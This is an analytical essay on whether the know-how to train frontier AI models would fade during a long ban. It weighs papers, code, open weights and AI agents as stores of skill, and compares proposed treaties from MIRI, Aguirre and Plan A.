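Intel's policy for moving a process to a new factory shows how little its engineers rely on written specifications. Under the policy, called Copy Exactly, they reproduce the old factory's equipment and settings, including details with no known effect, because they can't be sure which details matter. This protects them from discovering, as happened with Fogbank, that a seemingly unimportant detail was essential, but only while there is a working factory to copy.

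In July 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, postponed production at its first factory in Arizona from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few local workers had the expertise to install the equipment, and that the company would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. TSMC had already sent newly hired American engineers to learn in its Taiwanese factories. Local building unions denied that there was a shortage and accused the company of wanting cheaper labour, so missing skill may explain only part of the delay. Still, TSMC thought it necessary to send people across the Pacific to pass on skills in person, even though it had every document about its own process.

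A ban on general AI need not close any advanced chip factories. If they all closed for two generations, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument would probably apply fully to chipmaking. But phones, cars and ordinary data centres also use advanced chips, so chipmakers would go on training new engineers, just as nuclear power stations keep some weapons-related skills in use. A few specialities that depend heavily on AI customers, such as stacking very fast memory beside a processor, might shrink. Most chipmaking skills would survive, and a government or company that broke the ban could buy chips without learning how to make them.

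## Do papers, code and open model weights preserve the know-how?

AI developers have published far more about their methods than any government let its bomb designers publish, and some have released finished models for anyone to download. Suppose that frontier training stopped now and somebody wanted to restart it twenty years later. How far they got would depend on which records had survived:

| Surviving record | What it preserves | What a newcomer would still lack |
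|---|---|---|
| Research paper | An idea, and evidence that it worked | Code, many settings, the failed attempts |
| Detailed technical report | The design, main settings and some of the reasons | Usually the data, often the training code |
| Training code | An exact procedure | Data, suitable machines, experience of large runs |
| Full release with data and logs | Nearly everything needed to repeat one model | Judgment about how to make a better one |
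| Model weights | The finished model's abilities | The means of making the next model |

### Papers and technical reports

A paper at a leading AI conference is typically about eight pages long, according to Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, so researchers have to leave out most of what they did. To test how much this matters, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, then spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and at least partly reproduced half of them. They succeeded with 86 per cent of the studies whose researchers had shared both code and data, and 33 per cent of those whose researchers had shared only data.

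The samples were tiny, at 7 and 15 papers, and many of the failed attempts ran out of time, so a team with a year would presumably have done better. But the difference is large, and Gundersen and colleagues found no link between success and how well the authors had documented their code.

The authors still knew some of the missing detail, but after two generations hardly any of them would be left to ask. In an earlier study, the computer scientist Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing new code from the published descriptions. He succeeded with just over 63 per cent, and Gundersen and colleagues note that the figure rose to 84 per cent after he contacted the authors. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so their help may not explain the whole increase.

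Technical reports on large models go into more detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek published reports on its V3 and R1 models along with the weights, and others soon built on them. Moonshot started from V3's architecture when it made Kimi K2, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models. But DeepSeek did not release its training data. Hugging Face started a project to reproduce how DeepSeek had trained smaller models on R1's answers.

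The playbook is an attempt to write down what such reports omit. It describes the training of SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The team had to restart one run after a trillion tokens, and a subtle software bug damaged their training. Some of the playbook's advice is hard to guess. For example, training a small model on scientific papers can make it worse, even though the papers are full of knowledge. Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. An earlier Hugging Face manual, on training with many chips at once, drew on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's article *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

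These manuals make a good deal of tacit knowledge explicit, and a reader in 2046 could use them to avoid many old mistakes. But Hugging Face evidently doesn't expect anyone to become good at the work by reading about it. It calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

### Code, data and logs

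An attempt to rebuild OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 suggests how far outsiders can get with a paper and some code. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it withheld the largest version at first because it feared that people would use it to flood the internet with fake text, but it released code that defined the model's structure. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who had never worked with this type of network, spent about 200 hours trying to rebuild the largest version, using free computing from Google worth about $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need". Leahy announced that he had succeeded, but his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. Another researcher thought Leahy had used too little data and had probably missed some important training settings.

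Two graduate students at Brown University did better that August. Their model generally scored slightly below OpenAI's largest version and above its second largest. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 team for technical advice but received no reply. None of the laser builders Harry Collins interviewed had succeeded without help from people who had a working laser, so the students' success counts against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument. But the students worked in a field where many people were training similar networks, and Google gave them computing too. Someone starting after a long hiatus would not have such a field to learn from.

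Researchers have since shared much more of their code and data. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. They estimated that the share of papers others could reproduce had risen from 28 to 64 per cent. They calculated this by applying the two success rates from Gundersen's study, without repeating any experiments themselves, so the estimate rests on the same 22 papers.

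*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer work directly and found a similar figure. Five people, who had the original code and could use AI coding agents, independently reran the main experiments from 36 papers accepted by a leading conference in 2026. About 70 per cent of 1,463 published results were compatible with the reruns. In 12.5 per cent of cases the code ran but gave a different answer, and in 12.7 per cent missing files, software conflicts or faults in the code stopped the experiment. The rest needed too much computing or had restricted access. The sample was favourable because the papers were new and the researchers had already excluded some whose code or materials were unavailable.

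Wang and colleagues then had an AI agent work out how to run each experiment and write down the repairs, the settings and the reasons for them. Other agents, which had not seen this work, tried to reproduce the results that people had already reproduced. They managed 76.4 per cent with only the original code and 92.6 per cent with the improved code and instructions as well. The gap between the best and worst of the four models fell from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points. So someone could write down most of the missing knowledge once they had found it, and a good record largely made up for differences in ability. The experiments were fairly small, though, as the agents had a day for each paper and at most eight chips.

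One of the fullest records of a large training run comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the training text, the code, the logs and saved copies of the model from every stage. The larger version has 32 billion parameters. Training it took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent. That figure includes crashes and restarts but not the research that produced the training recipe.

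Someone in 2046 who had all these files and suitable machines could probably repeat the run and end up with a model from 2025. They could learn from the logs what a healthy run looks like, which newcomers now often learn from colleagues. They could also use teaching material such as *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), a library of training code with a beginner's course. But they could not learn from the files which changes would produce a better model, or what goes wrong in a much larger run. Kimi K2 has about thirty times as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 model, and companies that train models of that size rarely publish their data or logs.

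### Why weights differ from a blueprint

The records described so far help people make a model, whereas the weights are the finished model. Shevlane points out that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can store and copy it like a document, and they can also run it on a suitable computer to do useful work. With nuclear weapons, the information and the tool are separate. Spies gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but it still needed four years to build one. A finished warhead needs no further invention, but making another takes a factory, and warheads deteriorate without maintenance.

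Weights are also easy to hide and carry. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 model takes up about 64 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Every copy is exact, so the model's abilities survive even if nobody remembers how to train such a model.

A person with the weights can run the model. This takes less specialist skill than it once did, because users can often give a large model a new task by describing it in ordinary language. They can also adapt the model by training it further, usually on far less material than its makers used. Hugging Face made its Zephyr model this way in 2023 from the weights of Mistral 7B, another company's small model.

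Another option is to train a second model on the first one's answers. DeepSeek used R1 this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the improved model scored 70.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 15.7 per cent. A strong model's weights can therefore help people make other models strong without repeating all the work behind the first.

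Running the largest models is harder. In interviews that ended in 2021, an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that splitting a model with 200 billion parameters across several chips took "a very rare set of skills". Leahy estimated that the hardware for a model like GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When somebody pointed out in 2022 that anyone could download a much smaller model for free, someone else asked what they would download it to. Twenty years of ordinary progress in computing would probably remove most of this difficulty.

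### What the weights leave out

The Allen Institute's models show how much a developer has to add to get from one generation to the next. On the same mathematics test, its OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters scored 4.6 per cent, while its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size, scored 80.6 per cent. Between the two, the team assembled new training data, improved its software and taught the model to work through problems step by step. Anyone who had downloaded OLMo 2 had none of this, and nobody knows how to tell from a model's weights what its makers should have done differently.

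Old weights would still give a new team a big head start. The team could continue training an old model instead of starting from nothing, which Hugging Face says can be much cheaper even when it takes a trillion tokens. It could also use the old model to write and sort training examples, and to check whether its own models were improving. An advanced model might even do some of the research itself. But training on an old model's answers mainly brings a weaker model closer to the old one's level. To go well beyond it, the team would need harder tasks, better data or larger runs, and would have to learn from its own failures which of these were worth paying for.

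### Can copies be recalled?

The way a company releases a model determines who can use it and whether the company can stop them. Shevlane compares a downloaded model with an electronic book. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after finding that it had no right to sell them. It could do so only because it controlled the Kindles' software, and a laboratory has no such control over the computers of people who download its model.

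OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own machines and let people send requests over the internet, so it could monitor how they used the model and cut them off. This was also the easiest way to use such a large model, which probably reduced the pressure on OpenAI to release it. A government that wanted to remove models held this way could order a handful of companies to delete them. People who had used AI only through these services would have no copy of a model and no practice in running one.

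OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3, but its papers had shown that larger models trained with more computing power performed predictably better. Several Chinese groups went on to build similar models. Leahy thought that publishing this finding had done far more harm than GPT-3 itself. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company's lead from its computing power would last "a year, at best". Restricting access to a model is therefore most useful for gaining time, and only until another developer releases the weights of a similar model.

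### Will old models still run?

Copies may become useless even when nobody can take them back. A program usually relies on many other programs, called dependencies, and their developers change or withdraw them. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, studied 18,904 versions of Android apps that a community app store had rebuilt from source code since 2018. They could rebuild only 83 per cent of them again. Missing dependencies caused 76 per cent of the failures.

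Research software for machine learning may stop working sooner. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) reports that only 13 of 39 preserved projects could be evaluated on current systems, or 24 after repairs. The paper cautions that software that fails today may have worked in the past.

The places where people store files can disappear too. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), a paper on keeping computational research repeatable, gives the example of Google Code, a public site for storing software that has closed. Training data is probably at greater risk than weights because it takes up much more space, so far fewer people are likely to keep a copy. The main collection of cleaned text behind Olmo 3 has 9 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each is 36 terabytes, more than 500 times the size of the larger model's weights. Developers also have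 to tailor the code for a large training run to a particular type of chip, and nobody is likely to be selling the chips of 2025 in 2046.

People who care enough can prevent much of this decay. Nanni and colleagues cite a study of Nix, a system that preserves the environment in which software was built. Researchers using Nix could still rebuild more than 99 per cent of packages from 2017 to 2023. Average rates of decay are also a poor guide to whether a technology will vanish, because someone restarting it needs only one good copy. If 99 in 100 copies of a model became unreadable, the owner of the remaining copy could duplicate it.

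The software that runs a model is also fairly easy to replace, since it applies a fixed series of calculations to the weights. A competent programmer with a description of the model's design could write a new version, much as Raff wrote new code for most of his 255 papers. Training software would be a more serious loss. Hugging Face counts about 269,000 lines of code in Megatron-LM, which Moonshot used for Kimi K2, and rates it as hard for beginners to extend and debug. A newer alternative has about 9,000 lines but relies on a much larger library.

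So far, old model weights have remained usable. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used Mistral 7B and Zephyr, both released in 2023 and downloaded in autumn 2026, alongside much newer models. Three years is a short test, and the software of 2023 is still in common use. All the open models in the study came from one website, Hugging Face. An order to close that site would make old models harder to find, but it would not delete the copies on other people's drives.

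### Two verdicts

The capability of today's open-weight models will almost certainly survive as long as people have computers that can run them. A pause in training would not erase it, because people can keep and run copies without knowing how to train a model. To erase it, a government would have to find and destroy every copy, including those in other countries. The best closed models are easier to lose because their owners could delete them, but open models have recently trailed them by only months, so the loss would be small.

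The skill to make a much stronger model could fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that after a long hiatus, the surviving documents would not be enough to make the technology work. That is probably false for reproducing a model like Olmo 3, whose data, code and logs are all public. It is more plausible for models well beyond the best surviving ones, because the records would not contain solutions to problems that nobody had met when training stopped. Much of what the leading companies had learned from their largest runs would also be missing if they had kept it secret and then destroyed their files. A new team would have to recover that knowledge through its own experiments, but it would start with a working model, detailed manuals and the certainty that the method works. It would have much less to reinvent than a country that had given up nuclear weapons and kept only the blueprints.

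## Could AI systems supply the missing skill?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument assumes that the skill needed to build a technology exists only in people, who retire and die. In 1995 they also called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. If they were right, nobody could preserve the skill by storing it in a computer.

The barrier was real for the expert systems of that period. To build one, programmers interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules, so they captured only what the specialist could put into words. Engineers now train language models on examples of finished work, and then on tasks that a computer can mark, so nobody has to state the rules. A model can acquire skills that its makers could not describe, roughly as an apprentice does, and these skills are stored in a file that people can copy. If such a file contains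 the skill of training AI models, step 2 of the uninvention argument fails, because the skill no longer exists only in practitioners.

The evidence so far differs sharply between work done on a computer and work done by hand.

### Engineering

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures on AI engineering. It describes how much of its own work the company has handed over to its Claude models. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it runs the same test. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would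 need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The figure of 52 is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed, and says the useful comparison is between models, or between a model and a person, on the same task. The human estimate covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show what a good engineer would achieve in a week. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and reported the results itself.

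One of Anthropic's anecdotes is closer to the skill that OpenAI's engineers described, tracing faults in a huge training run. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. Companies naturally choose successes to write about, but Anthropic also gives an overall success rate. As judged by another copy of Claude, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier.

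Somebody reviving AI after a ban would start by reproducing old results, and AI agents have become good at this. CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the findings. According to Anthropic, AI systems managed about 20 per cent of these tasks in 2024 and nearly all fifteen months later. That fits the test by Wang and colleagues, whose agents reproduced most results from the original code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many other tests that a computer can mark. In one, run by Prime Intellect, agents searched for faster ways to train a model of about GPT-2's size, and the company reported that they beat its human baseline.

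### Deciding what to try

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the part of research that a computer cannot grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other about detecting when a model is given data unlike the data it was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would.

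The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People repaired a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

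Both graders nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were similar to the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were similar.

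Livermore's first designers had a similar weakness, since they could build their devices but could not foresee that the devices would fail. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising a predefined score.

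AI agents can do very well when their results can be scored. Anthropic asked a group of them to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

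Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment directly. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, the researcher had made a good choice, and the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

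An expert who is working well still has much better judgment than AI models. But after a forty-year ban, the person deciding what to try next would be a beginner, and nobody seems to have compared the models with beginners. Even if the models are a poor substitute for today's researchers, they could be better than anyone available then.

### How much work has Anthropic handed over?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where a model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or the one below,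 where a model does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at the highest level, where a model would notice a problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself.

Anthropic based these figures on its own records, including messages between staff, so outsiders had to take them largely on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since examined the company, with access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain too.

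Staff gave a more dramatic estimate. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Its interviewees said that models were working mainly as assistants. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

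These results show what models add to a company full of experts. They are much weaker evidence of what models could do for people who had never trained a large model, which is the situation that matters for uninvention.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic cut from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts partly by saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A few paragraphs in a public report could do that only if much of the useful knowledge can be written down. Anthropic may be overcautious, but its decision suggests that some of its most valuable know-how is secret rather than tacit, and could survive a long ban in the company's files.

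### Skill of hand and eye

Physical work has been a harder test of whether AI can supply the missing skill. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

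If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four and five people. With so few finishers, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each one, but they did this after the main analysis and the estimate had a wide margin of error. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about whether the models helped a little. Models have improved greatly since then, and no similar trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published.

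This kind of skill is plausibly harder for AI to supply because a model advising a novice can offer only more words and pictures. As Polanyi said of the cyclist, the learner must still find the knack. The model also depends on the novice to report what is happening at the bench, and a beginner is even less likely than Collins's laser builders to know which details matter. An agent working on training code has neither problem, because it does the work itself and gets the error messages and measurements directly. It can also try again within minutes.

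Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts about whether a machine could capture a practitioner's judgment therefore hold up better for biological and nuclear weapons than for AI research. A model might answer many of the questions a new nuclear weapons team would once have asked a retired designer, but the team would still have to learn to make the parts, which is what took the Soviet and British programmes years.

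Better robots could weaken the distinction by letting a model act on the physical world and learn from the results. Anthropic expects robotics to advance quickly once AI systems can improve themselves, but offers no evidence for this. For now, manual skills would probably still fade if nobody practised them.

### A practitioner that does not age

A stored model that can do AI engineering keeps its abilities for as long as somebody has the file and can run it, whereas forty years without recruitment would leave almost no weapons designers at work. The model's owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint.

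Such a model would also make the surviving documents more useful. An agent that can read an old manual, run the code, and diagnose and fix its failures would supply much of the background that readers two generations later would lack. It could also explain each step to its users, so that they gradually learned to do the work themselves.

The most serious objection is that today's models still depend on human direction. People chose the goal in every success described above, and when Kirgis and colleagues left agents to manage a whole project, the work was poor. Without supervision, a group of agents might waste a great deal of expensive computing on a bad plan. But a team trying only to recover what existed before the ban would need less direction than a team doing new research. It would know its goal from records of how well the old models had performed, and it could measure its progress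 with the old tests. Agents do best on tasks of this kind. They would be much less reliable if the team tried to go beyond the old frontier, where nobody could tell them in advance what a good result would look like.

An experiment could settle how much this helps. Researchers could give an open-weight model and a cluster of chips to capable programmers who have never trained a large model, deny them access to experts, and see how large a model they could train. None of the studies described here did this. The closest is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents got almost no technical help from people, but those agents ran experiments on existing models and did not have to keep a training run going for months.

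A stored model knows only the methods of its own time. That would be a severe handicap in an active field, but if work in the field had stopped, the model's knowledge would be almost as recent as anyone's. It would still be out of date about the surrounding technology, such as new chips and operating systems, and would have to work from their manuals. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment read unfamiliar literature and coped with faulty machines, which suggests that this is possible. However, chips made forty years later could differ from today's far more than one rented machine differs from another.

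Hardware is a firmer limit. A model does nothing until somebody runs it, and training a successor takes far more computing than running the old one. Engineering skill alone would not produce the chips. If a government could keep large clusters out of people's hands, the skill stored in a model would be of little use, much as a bomb designer can do little without plutonium. In that case, the control of chips would be what held the technology back, and any loss of skill would add little.

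The value of a stored model also depends on when the ban begins. Anthropic, citing METR's measurements, reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The models succeed at tasks of these lengths only about half the time, so the figures do not mean that anyone could leave a model to work alone for that long. Still, a ban in 2026 would preserve a model that can do much of a software engineer's work, whereas a ban in early 2024 would have preserved a tool that wrote short pieces of code for engineers.

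### Deleted models and released ones

The experiments by Anthropic and by Kirgis and colleagues all used closed models, which a government could order their owners to delete. People would then have to supply the skill again, and they might be out of practice. One Anthropic employee wrote that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another regretted that colleagues no longer asked one another for small favours, such as help with a script, because Claude was faster. Such favours are one way people learn who knows what, which is part of what Sims calls transactional knowledge.

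If engineers relied heavily on closed models that were later deleted, human know-how might fade faster than MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined. Engineers who had spent years supervising AI agents would remember what the agents had achieved, but perhaps not how to do it unaided. Factories may lose skills in the same way when they automate a craft, though they usually still have the machine.

This effect would matter only if no downloadable model could do the same work, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If open models trail closed ones in engineering by only a few months, as they do on Epoch AI's index, deleting every closed model would set a future team back by less than a year. The lag could be longer, since a general index may overstate how well open models handle long, untidy engineering jobs. Even then, a ban would have to begin before anyone released an open model able to help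 with the rebuilding. The agents that did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues ran on a model that Anthropic had already superseded by the autumn of 2026.

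## What would an AI ban have to stop for the know-how to fade?

Several well-known proposals would halt or slow the development of general AI, but none of them depends on people forgetting how to build it. They are meant to prevent new discoveries, or at least to control how quickly they come. Most would let many AI engineers keep practicing their skills, and one would train more engineers. To make the know-how fade, a government would have to interfere much more with ordinary teaching and commercial work.

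### The MIRI team's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its leaders expect superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty with a long commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026.

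Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so nobody could legally repeat it. But the limit still allows a good deal of practice. As a rule of thumb, a training run takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. For SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens, that comes to about 2 × 10²³, a fifth of the limit. With permission, a team could train a similar model and deal with many of the same faults. Inspectors would check that the team used only approved methods, so people could keep using old skills but not add to them.

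Small groups could practise without permission. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover better training methods for general AI, ways of training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

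Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that today needs a hundred times the legal limit on computing would fall within that limit in a little over four years. By one estimate, a single discovery, the transformer, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' ordinary progress. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same reason for restricting research as well as training.

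This argument does not depend on anyone forgetting anything. Scher and colleagues discuss how long a country that broke the treaty would need to build superintelligence, but they treat the delay as a matter of hardware. They say rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world had scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against proposing this because they think inspectors can track chips well enough, and because keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI.

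### The case for banning research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, defend a similar ban in *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They worry that a few more breakthroughs could let people train dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could monitor. Their example of a breakthrough is the 2017 transformer paper, which they say started the language-model revolution.

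The treaty text on the book's website bans more than the MIRI team's draft does. Its *Article VIII* would restrict any improvement in frontier methods that made AI more capable or efficient, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI team's draft restricts other kinds of AI only where they might lead to superintelligence, and it expressly permits research on specific applications.

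Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They guess that making it illegal to publish new ones would deter 99.9 per cent of people, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The MIRI team estimates that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If the guess were right for them, about 70 would carry on. The United States had about that many nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s, which was enough to preserve their know-how. But 70 people in hiding would have no large clusters. They could stay good at small experiments, and even make discoveries, while losing the skill to manage a very large training run.

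### Aguirre's limits and Plan A

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would also limit computing. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and instead building powerful tools that people can trust. His plan depends on the limits holding. It gives little reason to expect the know-how to fade, because an industry that built advanced AI tools would need many of the same engineers.

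In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, an essay that makes a very different proposal, called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the essay's six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. They want to delay it until 2040.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would watch each other's data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in places its inspectors could check, and China could be similarly confident about American chips. The two governments would then agree on how fast AI should advance and which methods to forbid.

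They would also open up research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, calls this openness the plan's "beating heart". *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out the version its authors prefer, in which the public could see nearly all the algorithms, code and documentation from every frontier project. The weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres. Anyone could buy time on the research computers and get the same access as a leading company's own staff.

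Plan A would therefore do the opposite of uninventing AI, because many more people would learn to train frontier models by doing it. Plan A accepts this so that independent experts can find mistakes in companies' safety claims. It also argues that a company would have less reason to race for a new algorithm if its rivals could see it immediately.

A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the essay, objected that the plan leaves out the most effective way to slow progress, which is for governments to punish researchers who share new knowledge with one another. Otherwise, the reader argued, somebody might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would no longer help.

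Plan A does try to slow the discovery of new algorithms, on the grounds that they probably can't be kept secret. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and walk out with it. Its rough estimates are that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects with open research, 47 per cent if companies published only edited reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to live on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. Plan A says these estimates were not made by security experts. It would also have governments steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks, or methods that work only on very large models.

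The penalties the reader wants would probably slow discovery, and Plan A is more vulnerable to a sudden breakthrough than the MIRI draft is. But penalties for sharing new knowledge would not remove any existing skill. They would also leave the American and Chinese governments with whatever their own researchers found, and either government could use it in secret.

The proposals compare as follows:

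| Proposal | What would stop | What would keep skills in use | What its authors rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI team's draft | Very large runs and research towards superintelligence | Approved medium-sized runs, small runs, narrow AI | Tracking chips and preventing discoveries |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Very large runs and a wider range of research | Work that does not improve frontier methods | Deterring breakthroughs |
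| Aguirre | General systems above the computing limits | An industry building AI tools | The limits themselves |
| Plan A | Development that is too fast or too dangerous | Open research and public access to research computers | Mutual inspection and control of the pace |

### What would have to end

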